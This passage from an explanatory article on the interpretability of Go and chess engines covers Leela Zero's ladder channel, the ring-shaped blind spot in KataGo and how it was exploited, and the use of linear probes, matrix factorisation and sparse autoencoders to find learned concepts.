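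How the network computes channel 118 remains largely unexplained. Du traced the important contributions to 154 combinations of layer and channel in the first four layers, but together these had an effect of only 31.5 per cent, about 40 per cent of what channel 118 achieved. After the fifth layer, the information spreads out again. Du judged that a complete map of the mechanism was not feasible, because the network has 10,240 combinations of layer and channel, while the largest such map made by then, for a language model, had 156 components to consider. She also did not find out how Leela Zero detects the start of a ladder, or why some late layers reduce its confidence in a good ladder move.

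Du knew which stone to add because players know what breaks a ladder. To use patching on an unnamed concept, researchers would have to find pairs of positions that differ in that concept and little else, without being able to define it.

The altered positions also need a plausible history of earlier boards. For chess, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) avoids this difficulty by patching a version of Leela Chess Zero that an earlier interpretability study had retrained to use only the current board. Doing the same in Go would be riskier, because the network needs the history to apply the ko rule. Altering the earlier boards as well may be safer.

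### Fighting liberties and territory

David Wu, the creator of KataGo, commented at length on Du's post. He does not introduce himself there, but he links to his earlier comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post about KataGo's weaknesses. He opens that earlier comment by identifying himself as KataGo's author, and Wang and colleagues name Wu as the engine's creator and main developer.

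Du had suggested studying how Leela Zero counts liberties. Wu warned her not to expect a count of literal liberties, because strong players care more about what he calls fighting liberties, the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of them inside an eye. The opponent must play a connecting move before he can fill the other without putting the new stone in atari. The capture then takes three moves, so the group has three fighting liberties.

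Wu points out that a group's number of fighting liberties can depend on the opponent. It might have four against one neighbour and six against another, because some of the extra moves only help in one of the two fights. A ko can also make the count something other than a whole number. He expects a strong network to track a fuzzy quantity of this kind, since that is what helps it choose moves.

If Wu is right, a researcher who compared a fighting-liberties channel with literal liberty counts would find a good match with puzzling exceptions. She might mistake the exceptions for a new idea when they reflect something every strong player considers. Nobody has shown that Leela Zero has such a channel, and Wu is only describing what he expects as an expert. He suggested that researchers start with eyes, because a group either has an eye or does not, and the network rarely needs to count beyond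 two.

Wu had better evidence about territory. Before KataGo, he trained a smaller network only to predict the next move in games between people, without giving it the results of the games or who owned which points. When he displayed some of its activations, one channel showed what any Go player would recognise as a rough map of territory. A network trained only to predict moves can therefore develop a familiar concept, presumably because players' moves depend on who controls which areas.

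The same network also had five channels that were active near the last move or the one before it. Wu could see that they behaved differently from one another but could not tell what any of them was for. The network learned them by imitating people, so they are unlikely to contain knowledge that people lack. An expert can therefore fail to interpret a channel even when it contains nothing superhuman.

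### Groups that form a ring

Sometimes an engine's version of a concept differs from the human one because the engine's is worse. The clearest example is a weakness that Wang and colleagues found by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. Their program loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, a setting they estimate to be much stronger than any human player. When they raised this to ten million positions, their program still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

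The program first makes a small living group inside an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with a closed ring of stones. The program then surrounds the ring from outside, slowly fills its liberties and captures it. A weak human player could easily save the ring, but KataGo plays elsewhere. It typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. One of Wang's colleagues, the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine, learned the method from the game records and used it to beat a top KataGo bot, even after giving the bot nine handicap stones. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero this way, so KataGo's hand-made inputs cannot be the only cause.

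Wu's explanation starts with how convolutions pass information between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long chain, the network could pass a running total from one end to the other, adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works for a chain with ends, even one with branches. In a ring, the total can return to its starting point and go round again, because it doesn't record which liberties have already been counted. The network could then count ten liberties as twenty or thirty.

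Wu thinks the same happens with eyes, and that this would be easier to test. A ring with one eye would seem to have two after a second lap, and the network would treat it as permanently alive because two eyes make a group safe. An inflated liberty count need not have this effect, since a group with many liberties can still be dead if it has no eyes and everything around it is safe. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape. Large rings whose safety is in doubt probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training does little to push the network towards a better method.

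The forum poster doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo correctly solves other problems in which a surrounded group shares liberties with the stones around it. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, because the errors appear when there is a large ring and disappear when he edits the position to break the ring, even if the group inside remains surrounded. He was more than 70 per cent confident that his explanation was broadly right.

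KataGo's activations support part of this. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones closes or breaks a ring of stones. In one hand-built pair, the change does not affect the score, the liberties or safety of any stones, or the best next moves, yet KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. In layer 26, two of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same two channels stood out when they compared KataGo with a later version that had trained on ring positions, but not when they changed a stone in a position whose ring was already broken.

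This is good evidence that the two channels are involved in the error and that the ring itself triggers it, but it does not show that any part of the network counts eyes or liberties repeatedly. Wang and colleagues caution that the problem may begin earlier, since the original and retrained networks already differ noticeably around layers 21 and 22. They did not patch the two channels as Du patched channel 118. A more direct test of Wu's idea would be to find a direction that tracks eyes and check whether its score keeps rising from layer to layer around a closed ring but settles when the ring has a gap. No such test seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

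Attempts to remove the weakness through training provide indirect evidence. In December 2022 Wu began starting about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from ring positions. Within six months the original attacking program had almost stopped winning. After further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against the improved KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a later attacker, which builds a larger ring, won 56 per cent of its games against KataGo's network of May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move. In related experiments, *Beyond the Board* found that each retrained network could resist the attackers it had encountered but not new ones.

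If KataGo had learned a way of counting that works on any ring, it should have handled new rings fairly well. It seems more likely to have learned exceptions for the kinds of rings it had seen. Wu's explanation could still be wrong, because ring fights vary tactically and some may be harder to learn than others.

KataGo's faulty notion of a living group is an unnamed concept by the definition in the first section. It agreed with the human notion so often that professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo for several years without discovering the difference. A direction that matched players' judgements of life and death in thousands of ordinary games could still represent the faulty notion instead of the human one. Leela Zero's checkerboards, on the other hand, resemble nothing a player would look for, but they only indicate who is winning.

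## Probing positions for the concepts that have names

Du's ladder experiment started from an idea players had already named. A search for unnamed ideas has to start with named ones too, because most of what it finds will already have names. Eyes, captures and territory matter in nearly every game, so a strong engine has almost certainly learned something close to them, and a direction that looks new may represent atari. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) give another reason to start with named ideas in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They argue that further study would probably be unproductive if a network's activations bore no relation to human concepts, whereas finding familiar ideas suggests that a deeper search could find more.

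### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple statistical model that predicts from a network's activation whether a position has some property. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an engine represents atari. A short program sorts 20,000 positions into those with a chain in atari and those without. She runs the network on each position and saves the activation after every block. For each block she then fits a separate logistic regression, which turns the activation a into a probability:

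p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Fitting adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for positions with an atari and low for the others. The weights form a direction of the kind described in the first section. Finally, she scores each probe on positions she left out of the fitting. These should come from games not used in the fitting, since two positions a few moves apart in one game are almost the same.

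Whether a chain is in atari follows from where the stones are, so the input already contains this information. McGrath and colleagues point out that later layers cannot add information, but they can make it easier for a simple model to read. The probe has to be simple because a more powerful one might learn to count liberties itself, and we would then learn nothing about the engine from its success.

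A linear probe could fit completely random labels, because the activation after one AlphaGo Zero block contains over four times as many numbers as the example has positions. To limit this overfitting, McGrath and colleagues add a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The penalty works badly for concepts that can occur anywhere on the board. If one channel marked every queen that could be captured, a probe with few weights would keep only the squares where queens are captured most often and miss the rest. The problem is probably worse in Go, which has 361 points to chess's 64 squares. This is another reason to use the same 256 weights at every point for local patterns such as atari.

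A probe's accuracy also depends on how the label is defined. Leela Zero stores stones by whether they belong to the player to move, rather than by colour. A channel that is high wherever that player has a stone marks black stones in half the positions and white stones in the other half, so a linear probe for "black stone here" will do poorly. Changing the label to "stone of the player to move" makes the same information easy to read.

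Many studies score probes by ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true cases above each possible cut-off on p against the share of other cases above it. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen position with the property gets a higher score than a randomly chosen position without it. Say a probe for ko gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three positions with a ko, and 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four without. The 0.9 is higher than all four scores in the second group, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than three of them, so the probe ranks 10 of the 12 pairs correctly and its AUC is about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy is misleading for rare properties. If 3 positions in 100 have a ko, a probe that always predicts "no ko" is right 97 per cent of the time, but its AUC is only 0.5.

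### Controls

An AUC of 0.83 might not reflect anything the network has learned. To check, researchers can fit the same probe to the raw input or to an untrained network, since even random weights turn a board position into thousands of numbers that a probe can exploit. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the second check on a network trained on the board game Othello. A small nonlinear probe recovered the contents of each square with an error of about 2 per cent in the middle layers, but similar probes failed on an untrained network.

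Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a stricter check for probes of language models. The control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control task.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, adapted this to Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with a chain of pieces. They shuffled the cells of every board in the same random way and kept the labels. The shuffled boards contain the same information, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. Probes detected two ladder patterns easily but with low selectivity, perhaps because these patterns lie along the edges and have few possible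 arrangements. The same shuffle would work in Go, where it would scatter the stones of every chain.

### Thirty Go terms in two networks

Tomlin and colleagues used linear probes to look for the vocabulary of Go players. They used 9,524 games on the 19 by 19 board from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players until 2016. The games had 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words. From an online glossary, they took the 30 terms that reviewers used most often, and they labeled each position by whether its comment contained the term. They added 60 control words, half of them the most frequent words in the comments, such as "the", and half about as frequent as the Go terms, such as "hope".

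The researchers probed two networks. One was an imitation network trained on 228,000 games to predict the next move, which played at the level of a fairly strong amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, a self-taught open-source engine similar to AlphaGo Zero. For each word, they fitted a logistic regression on every layer and on the raw board. They used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into ten parts, holding out each part in turn for scoring, and averaging the ten results. They reported the best layer's average.

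| Word in the comment | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| ko | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| atari | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| eye | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| cut | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| sente | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| shape | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| up (towards the centre) | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| "opponents" (a control word) | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The probes predicted Go terms better than control words, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵). The terms were also easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained one of the same design. But the scores for "eye" and "atari" look surprisingly low for engines this strong.

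Probes for the 30 terms in the comments scored lower mostly because of how the positions were labelled. They averaged 0.68 in the imitation network and 0.70 in ELF OpenGo, while probes for the four properties that Tomlin and colleagues detected by rule (eyes, cuts, walls and ladder moves) averaged 0.96 and 0.98. Eye, cut and wall are on both lists. A probe can predict whether an eye is there far better than whether a reviewer wrote the word, because reviewers often don't mention obvious eyes and ataris, and they discuss things that never happened in the game.

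The control word "opponents" scored 0.89 in ELF OpenGo, and pincer was the only Go term that scored higher. This does not mean that the network has a concept of "opponents". Tomlin and colleagues think control words like this are predictable because reviewers use them in connection with particular Go concepts.

The highest scores may also partly reflect how early in the game a position occurs. After pincer, the best-predicted terms in the imitation network are joseki and *fuseki*, the opening phase of the game. Reviewers use all three mostly early in a game, so a probe could predict them fairly well just by estimating how many stones are on the board. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where a probe might predict success merely from how far a model has got in its working. One of its controls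 shuffles the real labels among states at the same point in the sequence. The real probes still beat the control probes by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. The equivalent control in Go would shuffle the labels among positions with the same move number. Until someone runs it, it is hard to know how much of the 0.91 for pincer depends on information about pincers rather than the stage of the game.

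Tomlin and colleagues found the rule-based properties mainly in early layers and the terms from comments mainly in middle to late layers. They infer that reviewers write about more abstract patterns. That explanation would fit a vague term like "influence" better than "eye".

### What a correlation of 0.97 means

Words that were easy to predict from the imitation network were also easy to predict from ELF OpenGo, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of scores. The self-taught engine may therefore have much the same concepts as the network that learned from people.

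That conclusion is partly justified, because most Go terms were slightly easier to predict from ELF OpenGo than from the imitation network. Learning by self-play therefore did not make human ideas harder to find.

The correlation adds little to this, because the labels for both networks came from the same comments. Reviewers use "up" in so many ordinary senses that no probe could predict it well, whereas "pincer" has one narrow meaning. This difference alone would make the two networks' scores correlate, even if the networks represented Go quite differently. Nobody compared the probes' directions themselves.

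The scores for the 30 terms also don't show whether ELF OpenGo has concepts that no player has thought of. They could be exactly the same whether it had no such concepts or hundreds of them.

ELF OpenGo scored noticeably higher than the imitation network for ko, eye, atari and overplay (an overly aggressive move), but these differences aren't clear evidence of an effect of self-play either. The networks also receive different inputs. ELF OpenGo's input includes a history of earlier positions, while the imitation network receives liberty counts and ko information directly. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that this may explain the differences for ko, eye and atari. It does not explain the difference for overplay, which they say might be due to playing strength, though they have not confirmed this.

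### When and where chess concepts appear

For chess there are much cleaner labels. Older versions of Stockfish, the leading chess engine, judge positions with a hand-written formula whose parts have names like material, mobility and king safety. McGrath and colleagues used the parts of Stockfish 8's formula as labels, along with 116 simpler properties that they programmed themselves. They probed AlphaZero's network at every layer and at many points during a million training steps. For numerical concepts, they measured success by the share of the variation that the probe explained:

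r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the concept's true value in a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. An r² of 1 is perfect, and a probe that always predicts the average gets 0.

Many concepts began to appear at around 32,000 training steps. The probe for Stockfish's overall score did badly early on, improved after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps, its r² was above 0.75 by the tenth of the network's 20 layers. The probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate grew more accurate throughout the network, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without any tree search. A second training run gave very similar results.

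McGrath and colleagues also asked which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Material became important first, at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, compared games between successive versions before he saw these results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of material, which the 16,000-step version lacked, and that the main gain by 64,000 steps was in king safety.

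Some concepts, including threats and the difference in material, were easiest to read in the early layers and harder to read later. The network may discard the information after using it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The layer where a concept is easiest to read also depends on how the concept is used. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues found that the same patterns were clearest in the final layers when they could win the game immediately, and in the middle layers when they were part of a longer plan. A researcher who checks a candidate from Leela Zero against named concepts should therefore probe every layer, because atari could be easy to read ten blocks before the layer where she found her candidate and hard to read at that layer.

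### Removing the familiar openings

A probe trained on ordinary games can learn what usually accompanies a concept rather than the concept itself. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested for this with Chess960, a variant that randomises where the pieces behind the pawns start, making memorised openings useless. They studied a large neural network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search but is much weaker at Chess960.

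Lomasov and colleagues took six strategic concepts from a standard collection of 1,500 labelled positions. Experts then chose 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. Logistic regression probes trained on standard chess were right about knight outposts, which are secure advanced squares for a knight, 79.60 per cent of the time on standard chess and 67.92 per cent on Chess960. For control of the centre, accuracy fell only from 70.62 to 69.17 per cent. Lomasov and colleagues summarise the drop as 10 to 20 per cent, but it ranges from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all the concepts and methods in their results.

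Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. They may be right, since it also plays Chess960 badly. But the probe could be at fault. It may have learned to detect something that correlates with knight outposts in standard openings, and missed a general representation of them in the network. Forty positions per concept is also a small sample, so chance could have affected the results considerably.

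Joseki play a similar role in Go. A comparable test would fit probes on professional games and score them on games that begin with a few randomly placed stones. If the labels came from rules, as they can for atari, they would be equally reliable in both sets, so annotator error could not explain a drop in accuracy.

Accuracy also fell with depth, from a best of around 80 to 85 per cent in the early layers to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues describe the later representations as alien. McGrath and colleagues found a similar decline in AlphaZero, which suggests a less dramatic explanation, that the network no longer uses these concepts or stores them in another form. Still, the layers where human labels explain least are a sensible place to look for new concepts.

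### Whether the engine uses what a probe finds

Even a good, well-controlled probe shows only that a property can be read from the activations, and that property may play no part in the network's output. The ladder-tracing channels that Du found in Leela Zero, for example, did not affect its decision. Belinkov (2021) reviews this problem for language models in *Probing Classifiers*, and the studies he covers disagree about how often it occurs. In one, researchers used a probe to alter the activations and concluded that it had found features the model used. In another, researchers removed properties such as parts of speech and concluded that probes do not always find such features.

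A probe can score well even when the network does not represent the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) sets up an artificial text task in which the network's representation lacks the concept. When the concept was unrelated to the network's main task, the probe was right about half the time, as expected by chance. As the concept and the task became more closely correlated in the data, the probe's accuracy rose, although the representation still lacked the concept. Similarly, a probe for eyes would probably score fairly well on a Go network that tracked only how tightly the enemy surrounds each group, because tightly surrounded groups often lack eyes.

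Such properties are difficult to separate by changing the position. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that cannot move without exposing its king to check. Moving the queen to prevent its capture puts the king in check and changes many other concepts as well. Go has the same difficulty, since adding a stone to rescue a chain from atari may also connect two groups or create an eye. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem but may put the network in a state that never occurs in play. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues also built positions to test whether the engine acted on each concept.

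### What the named concepts leave unexplained

Labels for named concepts can also help to locate unnamed ones. A researcher predicts the engine's judgement from the named concepts alone, and then studies the positions where the prediction is furthest off. McGrath and colleagues' model of AlphaZero's value would serve for Go too:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + b)

The c's are the values of the named concepts, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and +1. The remainder, v − v̂, is the part of the engine's value that the named concepts do not account for. If the prediction is 0.10 for the player to move and the engine's value is 0.45, the remainder is 0.35. She would calculate the remainder for a few hundred thousand new positions and look for what the positions with the largest remainders have in common.

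The policy rates moves, so it needs a slightly different treatment. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applies a suitable measure to chess. For each concept, it calculates the average change that a layer's favoured moves would cause, weighted by the moves' probabilities. In Go, a move that the policy rates highly but that improves none of the named concepts would be worth examining more closely.

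Go has lacked labels for its looser terms, but this is improving. Press and Golubev obtained yes-or-no tests for Go, including one that estimates territory from the density of nearby stones and another that combines local influence at two scales. Both are crude versions of what players mean. KataGo's ownership output would label territory more accurately, but using it here is risky because it is the engine's own judgement. If an unnamed concept works by changing which points Black is likely to own, the label would already include its effect and leave no remainder.

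Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, studied a version of the chess engine Stockfish that has both a hand-written evaluation formula and a stronger neural network. The best linear combination of the formula's named concepts explained less than half the variation in the network's evaluations. Some of the remaining variation might come from new ideas.

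They then looked at positions where the formula and the network disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The common themes were forks (attacks on two pieces at once), mating attacks and pawns about to promote. The formula's measure of king safety did little to explain the network's judgements, although the network assessed attacks on the king more realistically than the formula did. Every theme they describe is familiar to chess players. The network was simply better at recognising these themes than the rules programmers had written.

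McGrath and colleagues looked at a related error, in positions where their probe's estimate differed most from Stockfish's overall score. The probe rated White too highly in 12 of these, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's search plays out such exchanges before relying on the formula, whereas AlphaZero's network has to allow for them. Leaving out Go positions with a capture pending would help, much as Press and Golubev leave out chess positions in the middle of an exchange.

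Noisy labels also leave some variation unexplained. If an engine's evaluation depended only on the true lead in territory, and the errors in the researcher's estimates of that lead had a quarter of the lead's variance, the best possible r² would be 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. A fifth of the variation would remain unexplained even though the engine used no other concept.

Missing labels probably matter more. A list of Go concepts that omitted sente, good shape or Wu's fighting liberties would leave them in the remainder. The outputs of probes trained on comments could fill the gaps, but the sente probe for ELF OpenGo had an AUC of 0.66, so its output would account for very little of sente.

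Named concepts may also combine in ways that a weighted sum can't express. A second eye saves a surrounded group, but a third makes it no safer. No fixed weight per eye fits this, so the formula would misjudge such groups even if every eye were labeled correctly. A more flexible model could learn the rule, but like an overlong formula for feature C, it could also reproduce an unnamed concept without anyone understanding it.

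A small remainder doesn't prove that the engine has no unnamed concepts, either. If an unnamed concept usually occurs together with thickness, the regression will give thickness extra weight and attribute most of the unnamed concept's effect to it.

The researcher could also train a probe to predict the remainder from a middle layer's activations, which would give her a direction to test. That direction would blend everything missing from her list, so she would still have to separate sente and the miscounted eyes from anything new.

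## Searching for features without labels

A probe for what the named concepts leave unexplained gives only a single direction that mixes several features. To separate them, researchers can look for structure in the activations themselves. McGrath and colleagues did this after probing AlphaZero for known chess concepts. They point out that a list of labelled concepts biases researchers towards the concepts on it and may lead them to overlook others.

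Methods that don't use labels search for a set of directions that together reproduce the recorded activations. Researchers still have to work out what each direction means, but they don't have to think of the concept in advance.

### Thirty-six factors for each layer

McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes every activation as a sum of a few recurring patterns. They ran AlphaZero on 10,000 random chess positions and, for each of its 20 layers, recorded the 256 channel values at every square. For one layer this makes a table with 640,000 rows, one per square, and 256 columns. The method looks for 36 patterns, called factors, each of which is a list of 256 numbers. It also gives every row its own 36 weights, so that the row a is approximately

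a ≈ w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w₃₆F₃₆

The factors F are the same for the whole layer, and only the weights w differ from square to square. A computer adjusts both to minimize the total squared error. No factor or weight may be negative, so one factor can never cancel part of another. This constraint suits AlphaZero, whose activations are never negative, and it would suit Leela Zero for the same reason.

To interpret a factor, McGrath and colleagues coloured the squares of a board by its weights. One factor in the first layer marked diagonal moves of up to three squares towards the upper right, which suggests the network needs several layers to compute longer ones. A factor in the third layer counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square, which would help in judging exchanges. Another factor seemed to rate the moves available to the player, and it was high on a square with an undefended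 enemy queen.

These are all ordinary chess ideas, and McGrath and colleagues picked them from 720 factors. They could not explain most of the factors in the later layers. They suggest three possible reasons, none of which involves an idea new to chess: 36 may be the wrong number of factors, information about a square may no longer be stored at that square, or some factors may be too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier layers.

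Looking at the boards where a feature is active can also mislead. In a related experiment, McGrath and colleagues measured which chess pieces are usually present when a single activation is high. One activation in the first layer responded to a pattern of pieces near the centre, and it also correlated with rooks in two corners. It could not have detected the rooks, because at that layer it receives information only from the neighbouring squares. The correlation arose because the central pattern occurs mostly in openings, when the rooks have not yet moved. A Go feature could seem to respond to an empty corner for the same reason.

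### How a sparse autoencoder works

Thirty-six factors are too few if a layer contains hundreds or thousands of features. It may even contain more features than channels. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* that a network can represent more features than it has channels by giving each feature its own direction, as long as only a few features are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. It would make single channels hard to interpret, because each would take part in many features.

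A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained to undo this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) applied similar methods to an Othello network, mainly to trace how the features connect.

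The autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation a into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero:

f = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights W and the constants b and c. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features:

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

Each d is a direction of length 1, and the whole set of directions is called the dictionary. Training adjusts everything to reduce the loss

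L = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Without this second penalty, a dictionary with more directions than channels could rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways, and there would be no reason for any of them to be meaningful.

A toy network with two channels shows how this works. Suppose the dictionary has three directions:

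- d₁ = (1, 0) for "this chain is in atari"
- d₂ = (0, 1) for "a ladder works here"
- d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) for "this chain is in atari and the ladder works"

The activation is (1.2, 1.6). The decoder can rebuild it exactly as 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂, with a total strength of 2.8, or as 2d₃, with a total strength of 2. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the first and 0.20 for the second, so training favours the single feature. Training also underestimates the strength of d₃, an effect called shrinkage. The loss is lowest at a strength of 1.95 rather than 2, because the small error adds less to the loss than the reduced strength removes.

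The toy network also shows a danger in looking for unnamed concepts. If two named ideas often occur together, the loss can favor a single feature for the pair because it penalizes using two. No Go term would fit that feature, even though it would not represent a new idea in the engine.

Several variants change how the autoencoder keeps f sparse. One keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets anything below it to zero. Gated autoencoders reduce shrinkage by computing which features are active separately from how strong they are. Karvonen and colleagues get similar results with less compute by gradually changing the penalty during training from the sum of the features' strengths to nearly a count of the active features.

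### Dictionaries for chess and Othello

Board games are a good test of a dictionary because a program can check which properties each position has. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 autoencoders for each of two small language models, one that predicts chess moves and one that predicts moves in Othello, where players capture discs by enclosing them and flipping their colour. The models receive only lists of moves, so they must infer the board position from the moves.

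The known properties were simple facts such as "there is a white knight on f3", 768 of them in chess and 128 in Othello. Karvonen and colleagues scored the dictionaries in two ways, both using F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of positions where a feature is active that have the property. Recall is the share of positions with the property where the feature is active. For coverage, they found the single feature with the best F1 for each property and averaged these scores. For board reconstruction, they kept the features with at least 95 per cent precision for each property, predicted that the property was present whenever any of those features was active, and scored the predicted boards on 1,000 new games.

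| Game and measure | Linear probe | Autoencoder, trained model | Autoencoder, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

An appendix gives lower chess scores for the trained model, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, but reconstruction is also well above coverage there. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap to features that respond to combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. The knight is always present when such a feature is active, so the feature's precision for the knight is 1. But if only 30 per cent of the positions with that knight also have the pawn, its recall is 0.3 and its F1 is 0.46. Many features of this kind can together reconstruct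 the board, although none of them stands for a single piece.

The dictionaries did much worse on chess ideas that matter for strategy. For forks, the best feature had an F1 of 0.38, against 0.68 for a linear probe. For pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing its king, the scores were 0.33 and 0.67. If a dictionary can miss an idea that a probe partly detects, finding no new ideas in a Go engine's dictionary would be weak evidence that the engine has none.

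An ordinary idea can also easily look foreign. One feature responded to a knight on e2 or e7, squares on opposite sides of the board. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that it responded on e2 when Black was to move and on e7 when White was, so it probably marks an enemy knight on the e-file, one square in front of the opponent's back rank. A list of properties written in terms of Black and White would not have explained it.

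Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, looked for something closer to strategy in an Othello model. (Jason Du, the first author, is not the Haoxing Du who studied Leela Zero.) They labelled stable discs, which no later move can flip, in 104,000 positions, and found features that predicted these labels, mostly in layers 2 to 4 of 8. But the model had learned from random legal moves, so nothing in its training rewarded stability. The features also varied between training runs, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that they may be simpler features for edges and corners. The researchers found these features by comparing them with labels, so the result doesn't show that a dictionary can reveal an unexpected idea.

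### Comparing two lines of play

The closest published work to a Go study is on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source AlphaZero-style engine. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) trained a dictionary of 2,048 features on Leela's activations, treating each square as a separate example. He wanted to find features related to the engine's plans rather than to the current board.

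Each example pairs the starting position with a later one, either from the line the engine prefers or from a worse line. Poupart divides the dictionary into common features, c, and differentiating features, d, and adds a term to the loss:

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The plus and minus signs stand for the better and worse lines. The first part adds up the differences between the common features in the two lines, so training pushes those features to be equal in both lines. The second part multiplies each differentiating feature's strengths in the two lines, so it penalises any that is active in both. A feature that is active only in the better line adds nothing to the second part, and it might reflect what makes that line better.

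The separation was weak. Poupart tested whether a linear probe could tell from the features which kind of line of play a position came from. Its F1 was 0.566 with the differentiating features and 0.537 with the common ones, although Poupart writes that the common features did better. With equal numbers of both kinds, random guessing would score about 0.5. Some features responded almost only to one corner square, and others to a single line of play that they had in effect memorised.

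Poupart interprets two hand-picked features, one related to protecting pieces and one to threats by a rook, and both are familiar ideas. The dictionary reproduced only about 81 per cent of the variation in the activations. The variation it missed could contain a new idea, especially a rare one, because missing something that occurs once in 100,000 squares hardly raises the average error.

### Better for discovery than for detection

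Linear probes beat the autoencoders on every measure in Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, but Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such comparisons test autoencoders on the wrong task. They review experiments on language models in which autoencoders did worse than simpler methods, and note that the researchers in each had chosen a concept in advance and tried either to detect it in text or to make the model write about it. In one experiment, classifiers using an autoencoder's features did no better on 113 text-classification tasks than classifiers using the original activations. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, since an imperfect copy of an activation contains less information than the original.

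Autoencoders have been better at finding unknown concepts than at detecting ones researchers had already chosen. For example, researchers examined what a language model represents after writing the first line of a rhyming couplet. They found an active feature for "rabbit", the word that would end the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme ahead. A probe for "rabbit" might have detected the concept more accurately, but nobody would have had a reason to train one. Unreliable features also matter less when searching for new concepts, because researchers can check a suggested concept by other means before relying on it.

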